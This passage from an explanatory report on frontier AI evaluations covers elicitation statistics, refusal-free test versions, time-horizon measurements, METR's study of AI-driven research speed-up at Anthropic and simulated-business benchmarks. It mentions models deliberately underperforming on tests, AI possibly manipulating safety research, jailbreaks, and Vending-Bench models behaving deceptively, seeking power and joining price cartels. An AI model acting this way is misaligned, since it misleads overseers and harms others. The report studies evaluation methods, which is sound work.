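(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 5.8%

If a model fails a task in all 50 runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 5.8%. That is not very reassuring, because at that rate 100 attempts would have a 99.75% chance of at least one success. If it fails in all of only five runs, the upper bound is 45%. McFadyen and colleagues gave each model five runs per task in each condition, which is enough to compare averages over dozens of tasks but too few to learn much about any single task.

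Testers would need about 5,840 runs without a success to be 95% confident that an attacker with 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. That is roughly 58 runs for each of the attacker's attempts. AISI's runs cost around $10 each on average with a limit of 50 million tokens, so this would cost about $58,000 for a single task. An attacker who pays $10 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time would spend much less, an average of $1,000 per break-in.

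Better elicitation is a more efficient way to find the ability than thousands of repetitions. If a better scaffold raised the success rate from 1% to 20%, testers would need only 14 runs for a 96% chance of seeing at least one success. They can also score partial progress. A model that completes 25 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones has failed, but that result isn't reassuring.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can keep trying. Failed break-ins may alert the defenders, and a failed attempt to grow a pathogen uses up time and materials. Retrying also helps more when the attacker can recognise a success. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the score by 25 percentage points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when it did not. A hacker usually knows at once whether a login worked, so repeated attempts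 are especially useful in cyberattacks.

The upper bound also applies only to the set-up the testers used. If the model had no debugger in any of the 50 runs, the result gives no bound on what the model could do with one.

### Fine-tuning and versions that do not refuse

Unlike prompts and scaffolds, fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on examples of the task. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), researchers trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. Giving the model a few worked examples, or writing the beginning of its answer for it, worked reasonably well. Activation steering, which changes the signals inside the network while the model runs, did not work well. These researchers knew which ability they had hidden, an advantage that testers of a new frontier model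 lack.

Fine-tuning also needs examples to train on. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply examples of a type of attack that no human has discovered, so the method may miss abilities that go beyond human ones. Fine-tuning can also teach the model something it could not do before. That ability is still relevant to the test if attackers could do the same training, but the test may overstate the danger if the company keeps the model on its own servers and does not let customers fine-tune it.

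A simpler problem is that testers can mistake refusals for inability. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping special versions of a model for testing, with weaker refusals and possibly some fine-tuning for the dangerous ability. It reasons that even attackers with few resources can get around refusals with basic fine-tuning or jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards).

Some companies release the same model with different levels of protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the two are the same model, but that Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open only to vetted users. Anthropic used Mythos for its main risk tests, which makes sense because a test of Fable would partly have measured its filters. But a version with looser safeguards may still refuse some requests, so testers need to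 check whether any failed runs were refusals.

### Testers only need to beat the attackers

The argument that failure proves little is weaker for misuse, because a developer only has to find what a likely attacker could get out of the model, not the limit of its ability. If experts with a large budget cannot make the model useful for an attack, even when they can fine-tune it and use a version that does not refuse, an amateur with the public version probably cannot either. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle.

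The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to put as much effort into bringing out a model's abilities as attackers realistically would. Almost anyone could fix a poor prompt, so testers should fix it before they count a run as a failure. Other weaknesses are harder to fix, and testers have to judge whether a particular attacker could fix them. AISI considers each type of attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power.

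Testers can be sure of outperforming attackers only if they have thought of the route the attackers will take and the company protects the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that define the model. A thief who stole the weights could fine-tune the model just as the testers did. If a developer publishes the weights, attackers start from much the same position as the testers and have far longer to work.

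Testers will find it harder to outdo states than amateurs at bringing out a model's abilities, because states may have more money and expertise than the testers and keep the full extent of their own abilities secret. Barnett and Thiergart observe that a state might find it easier to use its own specialists than to get help from a mediocre model. This no longer applies once a model is better than the specialists, or makes attacks cheap enough to run in huge numbers. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time would overlook important threats or fail to bring out what models could do.

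The reply is therefore convincing when the attackers are amateurs using a well-protected model, but much weaker when they are states. It fails when a model acts on its own, because no outside attacker has to bring the ability out. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a misaligned model could use abilities that testers never found, or deliberately underperform on the test.

If a model isn't hiding its abilities, it seems unlikely to perform better on its own than engineers could make it perform by retraining it. But a model used inside an AI company may have weeks of computing time and access to the company's code, and a test with a small budget and a few tools would not show what it could do with those resources. The test should give the model at least the resources it will have in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case partly on the claim that the company's models are "unlikely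 to have strong covert capabilities", and lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

### Improvement after release

Even a good test measures only what people could get the model to do at the time. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have found hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% in CyberSecEval 2 to 100% in Project Naptime within months because other people had built better tools for it.

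Falling prices have a similar effect. Suppose a run with 50 million tokens costs $10 and the price per token halves every year (an invented rate). After three years the same $10 would buy 400 million tokens. An attack that was too expensive when the developer tested the model could become affordable even if nobody finds a better method.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests either allowing room for better techniques when judging a result, which is one purpose of a safety buffer, or treating the result as valid only for a limited time. A developer could set a date for the next test and bring it forward if someone publishes a much better scaffold. If the new test finds a dangerous ability, the developer can still restrict a model that runs on its own servers. It cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded, so it has to allow for years of improvement by others when deciding whether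 to publish them.

### What outside evaluators can try

Outside evaluators can check a company's conclusions independently, but they can use only the elicitation methods the company permits. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | What it adds to elicitation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, versions without refusal training, filters that evaluators can switch off | Evaluators can distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability | At least 20 business days |
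| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, control over how the model selects its words, and the probability of each output token | Evaluators can train for the ability and measure rare answers more precisely | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to the model's internal signals and more flexible fine-tuning | Evaluators can look for abilities that do not show in the answers | More than 20 business days |

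The probabilities available at AL2 help with the statistical problem. If a dangerous answer is short and has a 1% chance of appearing, evaluators can calculate that chance directly instead of sampling responses until it appears. The calculation is less useful for a cyberattack with hundreds of steps, where the result also depends on how the target responds.

The time limits come from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new tests, build their own scaffolds or rerun tests that went wrong. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that no company appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 days. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. No outside evaluator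 had tried AL3 on a model with private weights.

Companies have some reason to be careful, because deeper access could help someone copy the model or learn how to defeat its safeguards. Longer tests can also delay a release and take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is already feasible, because evaluators can do this work through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers.

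Recent evaluations have been short, but evaluators have sometimes received useful internal information from the developer. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 at the start of September 2026, METR (2026) had 10 business days with the model and could see its reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR also had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5, which it tested on five tasks and reported on later in September. Both periods were half as long as the European code calls appropriate. Internal results can make up for some of the lost time, but evaluators who use them also rely on how well the company elicited the model's abilities.

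More time with the model would not always be enough, because evaluators also need sufficiently hard tasks. In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. METR could not find one, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It therefore also used the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic to judge the model.

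Outsiders may also test a different version of the model from the one the company releases. METR made its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, almost seven weeks before it published them. It used a snapshot that a later report calls "Model 3 Early". The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers cannot yet reliably estimate how much a model's abilities change between snapshots. METR worked without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

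Companies still largely decide whether outsiders test their models. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), Anthropic for the first time left AISI out of its pre-release tests. METR did test Mythos 5.1, but for its ability to do AI research. Anthropic described the model's hacking abilities as the strongest of any model it had released, and AISI's work with large token budgets would have been especially useful for checking them.

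## Tests of whether a model can speed up or automate AI research

When AI models speed up AI research, they leave less time to prepare safeguards. Once a company's engineers use a new model for AI research, they can build the next model sooner, and that one helps them more. Meanwhile, the people who write tests, build filters, guard the weights and draft laws may keep working at about the same pace.

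If a test of research ability finishes just before a model's launch, the model may already have spent weeks or months working on its successor. The evidence may also become less reliable as research speeds up. Anthropic warns that AI systems might then do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that analysts would have to consider whether the systems had manipulated that research.

### Where developers draw the line

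OpenAI and Google each have two thresholds for self-improvement. Anthropic has one, which a model can cross in either of two ways. Google's higher threshold appears here as the company worded it in 2025.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | The model is a better research scientist than any human, or the company builds a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
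| Google | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost |
| Anthropic | None | The model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |

Anthropic uses an example to define doubling the rate of progress. If a company triples the computing power it uses for training and makes its algorithms three times as efficient in a normal year, the total gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Anthropic compares the current rate with the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the work.

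No company in the table has named a test score that would establish whether a model has crossed its threshold for AI research. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give much detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Tests could in principle show that a model can replace a research team before anyone relies on it to do so. A change in the speed of progress is much harder to detect in advance, although Anthropic's threshold also covers a doubling of that speed that the company expects but has not yet observed.

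### The time horizon

The best-known measure of how close models are to doing such work alone is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed it because nobody could say what ordinary benchmark scores meant for real work. METR asks people with relevant expertise to do a set of mostly software tasks and times them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% to near 0% as the tasks get longer:

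*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *P* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *P* is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen. For a model with a horizon of eight hours and a *β* of 0.7 (invented values), the formula gives these results:

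| Human time for the task | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's chance of success | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, though people often misread it as how long a model can keep working. The model may need only a few minutes. It may also be unreliable. The model in the example succeeds at eight-hour tasks only half the time, and its 80% horizon is only two hours. This hardly matters if a program can check the result, because four independent attempts at an eight-hour task have a 94% chance of producing at least one success, but it matters a lot if a mistake would waste a month of computing.

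METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the trend again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

| Period | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
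| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two columns cover mostly the same models, so much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. With the enlarged task set, METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper.

A time horizon that doubles every 109 days, or about 3.6 months, grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months.

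On 20 November 2026 METR published another update, with still longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. METR averages the times of successful human attempts at a task and treats the result as exact, although some people failed and some tasks have no successful attempt. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the reanalysis. The time horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis took failed human attempts into account, and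 an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, so the trend holds up. But a developer that sets a threshold at a particular horizon, say 40 hours, has to know the horizon itself. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals more than four months of progress, so the warning could come that much too early or too late.

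The formula also assumes that difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, which is only roughly right. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate this relationship without assuming a logarithm. It finds that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but that METR's assumption fits fairly well elsewhere. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, so some of the rapid growth that followed took less improvement than the chart suggests. The best models are now far beyond that range, so this is not a reason to discount their recent gains.

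### When a model outgrows the test

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or thirteen months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the test could not distinguish a model on the current trend from one most of a year ahead of it.

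The interval was so wide because the test had nearly run out of tasks the model could not do. To find the point where success drops to 50%, testers need many tasks that a model usually completes and many that it usually fails. If a model completes every task, the results fit a horizon of 100 hours as well as one of 10,000. The set had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. The upper end of the estimate therefore depended heavily on a few tasks, any of which might have been faulty.

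Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise for a while. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper bound for the previous model, Opus 4.5, fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the three months to February, already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in mid-January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, Cotra thought that forecast was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

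Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. If three people each spend 100 hours on a task at $100 an hour (invented figures), that task costs $30,000, and fifty such tasks cost $1.5 million. The cost doubles whenever the time horizon does. A person working full time would take longer to finish a single task of around 600 hours than the models' time horizon takes to double.

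The concept of a time horizon may stop being meaningful at that length. Cotra points out that a month-long software project can be divided into smaller jobs fairly well, unlike an hour of debugging. A group of AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to keep making progress on projects of almost any size, with some agents planning and assigning the work. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. Still, the possibility means that a developer should not assume a model needs a horizon of several years to take over a research programme.

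### Tasks that need judgment

METR's November update also included open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the results and considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

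Models probably get weak results on open-ended tasks because of how companies train them. In coding and mathematics, a computer can check an answer at once, so a developer can reward the model for millions of correct answers. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder, because people may take months to find out whether it was good. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weak results were no surprise, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

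Weak judgment would limit how much AI can speed up research. Suppose researchers spend 30% of their time deciding what to try and 70% carrying it out. Even if AI did the second part instantly, they would work only 3.3 times as fast. Choosing what to try would then be the bottleneck, and another doubling of the time horizon on coding tasks would reveal little about how well AI can do that. It would be more informative if a model produced an evaluation design that METR's staff wanted to use, although a test on which every model scores zero doesn't show how close models are to succeeding.

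Some critics doubt that the time horizon describes real work even in software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts extending METR's curve with data OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

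This comparison is a useful check on the forecasts, but it exaggerates the problem with the measurements. METR did not measure Naam's long horizons, which were converted into its units from scores on a general capability index. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to bad requests. If more than one request in five is impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out, no model can reach 80% on tasks of any length. Still, the internal data come from the work that matters for self-improvement, and they suggest that a developer should not take a 20-hour horizon on METR's tasks to mean that a model can replace an engineer for 20 hours.

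### METR's study of Anthropic

Evaluators can instead study the company developing the model. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

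The public part of the case depends on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

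Faster progress can have causes other than AI. METR was confident that the current acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

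Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

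METR's access still produced evidence that public data could not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump and otherwise kept its old pace. Including Anthropic's recent internal models makes that argument much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

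### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's threshold for the speed of progress is a factor of two, so an estimate of 1.9 falls just short of it. In its public risk report of August, the company said AI had sped up progress significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the company had plausibly exceeded two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

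METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version.

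An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of two, so it cannot show whether the threshold has been crossed. A longer study might not narrow the interval much, because the index is becoming saturated. But if a threshold is meant to give an early warning, a company should act when it can no longer show that it is below the threshold. By that standard, METR's July judgment was already reason enough to act. METR published it on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it refers to.

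### Why researchers speed up before progress does

Cotra's argument also implies that a company would have to triple its pace of improving algorithms to double overall progress, if its computing power grew as usual. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grew threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years (3 × 3 × 3).

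Researchers cannot achieve that just by working three times as fast, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally. With experimental computing unchanged, the rate of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much research labour. Applying the same model to smaller speed-ups gives:

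| Speed-up of researchers' work | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |

Cotra raises the last figure for labour to about ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The exact numbers depend on a very simple model and could be far off. The more robust lesson for early warning is that researchers may already be working several times as fast when a chart of overall progress shows only a modest change.

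If each improvement in the models speeds up researchers further, progress could keep accelerating. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Shortages of computing power for experiments, harder problems and weak judgment could slow this down. Anthropic redacted the evidence that would help outsiders estimate by how much.

### What companies can count

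It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up researchers' work. Asking them is quick but unreliable. Anthropic's staff informally estimated a speed-up of about 12 times from its internal models. This could be true only if the work that AI does not speed up had previously taken at most a twelfth of their time, about 8%, which is hard to reconcile with models that cannot yet design a useful evaluation. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic had relied on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had not considered that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

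A randomised trial would normally be better. Researchers randomly assign each task to be done with or without AI and compare the times. In METR's early trial, early-2025 models slowed experienced software developers down. The method began to fail with later models. Some developers refused to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the measured gain was too small. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

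Companies can also measure how much code their engineers produce. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because Claude writes much of the code and the amount of code does not measure its quality.

The share of research that AI directs is a more promising measure. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the first result. A company can track this share from month to month, and it should rise well before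 AI replaces all research staff. Its weakness is that the company decides what counts as leading. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures, but during METR's study it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

### Google DeepMind's different answer

Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind attributed an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

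Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. Both statements could be true if research problems are getting harder and AI is doing much of the work that keeps progress at its old rate. In that case, a steady index would not show how much the laboratory already depends on AI, and progress could speed up if AI's contribution started to grow faster than the difficulty of the problems. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but this one gives Google a good reason to measure again.

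Google and Anthropic may be at different stages, but their figures do not establish this. The shares of code changes (88%) and research work (26%) are different measures, and each company uses its own index.

### Which evidence comes first

Developers can run tests on tasks earliest, before any employee uses the model. But these tests have poorly predicted how much a company's work will speed up. METR had perhaps the best task measurements, and Mowshowitz points out that its team did not expect substantial acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

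The overall rate of progress is the measure closest to what the thresholds describe, but it is the last to show a speedup. After three months at double speed, a company's models are only three months ahead of the old trend, and one unusually good release can produce the same lead. By the time a company has enough models to be sure that progress has sped up, it has probably used several of them to build later ones.

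The most useful warning therefore comes in between, from measuring how much a new model helps the people who first work with it. For two weeks, a company could give the new model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams while the other half keep its predecessor. Because everyone would still have AI, employees would have less reason to refuse or to hold back tasks than in METR's trials. Senior researchers who do not know which model each team used could judge the results, including the choice of experiments. Two weeks is long enough to notice if one group gets far more useful work done, though not to see whether a research direction succeeds.

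Anthropic's policy suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards. A large gap between staff who have the new model and staff who don't would be a good threshold of this kind, because the company could still restrict the model before the rest of its staff came to depend on it.

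## Tests of strategic planning and of operating without human help

A model that can do every task in a research project or a cyberattack may still be unable to run the whole project or attack. That takes strategic planning, which means making a plan with many steps, adapting it to obstacles and opponents, and applying it in unfamiliar settings. The time horizon measures part of this ability, but in most of METR's tasks the model is told what needs doing and faces no opponent.

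Planning for political influence also belongs here, since it takes more than persuading one person in a conversation. To win a vote in a parliament, a model would have to work out whose support it needs, what each of those people wants and whom to approach first. It would also have to change its plan if a rival offered those people something better.

### How small errors add up

Long plans require very reliable steps. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the plan, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*:

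| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a failure, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance. The difference between the two models is easy to overlook on a test of single steps.

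The table assumes that errors are independent and that the model never fixes one. If a model makes an error on 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Learning to check its work can therefore help a model as much as a tenfold cut in errors. A test that gives the model no time or tools for checking will not measure this benefit.

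A model can't recover from some errors, such as going bankrupt or alerting the people guarding a system. Errors also tend to share a cause. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models failed at unfamiliar puzzle games. Most often, they correctly noticed a local effect, such as a button rotating an object, but misunderstood how the game worked. A model with such a misunderstanding will keep making related mistakes, and checking each step against the same misunderstanding won't reveal them.

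### Simulated businesses

Researchers can't let a model carry out a real attack that lasts for months, so they often test planning by having the model run a simulated business. This takes many of the same abilities, and money is a simple way to score the results.

In Vending-Bench 2, created by the testing company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them hostile, while deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The score is the model's final balance, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. In a version with three competing models, Claude Opus 5 came first with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is less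 than a fifth of the human estimate, but competition may explain part of the gap, since the estimate is for a machine without such rivals.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a harder simulation in which a model runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The model cannot see how satisfied customers are or what competitors plan, so it has to infer both from sales records, cancellations and social media. Research takes days or weeks to produce results, and customers' tastes and the wider economy keep changing. Only three of the 16 models finished any of their three runs with more than $1 million.

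| | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Program with simple fixed rules | $15.8 million | Not reported |

The program in the last row beat every model, but this comparison is a little unfair. The researchers chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator, whereas each model had to learn about the market as it went along.

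The models' unreliability is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. The bankruptcies would matter to an employer, but the good run matters more for an early warning, because someone who can tolerate failures could try again.

The final balance is also an imperfect measure of planning. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run had no customers left by day 420, but the score counted only cash. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, no model finished above its starting balance. The low scores therefore don't come only from the length of the task, so a developer can't treat them as a measure of long-range planning alone.

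Other simulations also show models failing over long periods. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests models on running a start-up for a simulated year, and only three of 12 models consistently ended with more than their starting capital. Some failed because they took on too much work at once. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), models had to manage a company's resources for 132 simulated months, and only 16% of runs survived to the end. If the risk were the same every month, the chance of surviving each month would be 98.6%. Raising that to 99.9% would lift survival over the whole period to 88%, so a modest improvement in the monthly chance could turn a failing model into a capable one.

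More realistic simulations are harder to score. *Business Arena* (2026) points out that real markets have hidden information and no single correct course of action, while simplified ones leave out much of what makes business difficult. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because a language model plays the suppliers and can reward promises that no real supplier would accept. Their own simulator mostly uses fixed equations, so persuasion is less likely to win a discount.

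Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on CEO-Bench when they ran in their makers' coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, than in the researchers' minimal scaffold. Chen and colleagues suspect the tools' instructions were too focused on software engineering. A developer that tested planning only with its standard product could therefore underestimate how well its model plans.

A low score can also reflect better behaviour. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier models but no longer showed their deceptive and power-seeking behaviour, although it still joined price cartels. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier behaviour. Opus 4.8 may also have planned less well, so its balance alone doesn't show why it earned less. A capability test should use a version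 of the model that will do whatever the simulation allows.

### Games with several players

Opponents make planning harder because they react. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. Players can rarely win without allies, and any ally may break a promise, so few games resemble political strategy as closely. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game in an online league. But Cicero combined a language model with a planning program built for Diplomacy, so its success is weak evidence about what a general-purpose model can do.

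*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) tested general-purpose models in a simulated coffee trade with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. The tested model ran one roaster for 90 days while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. As the tested model, Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, an average of $15,925, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369. Claude Opus 5.5 came third with $5,577, and a simple rule-based program earned $3,163.

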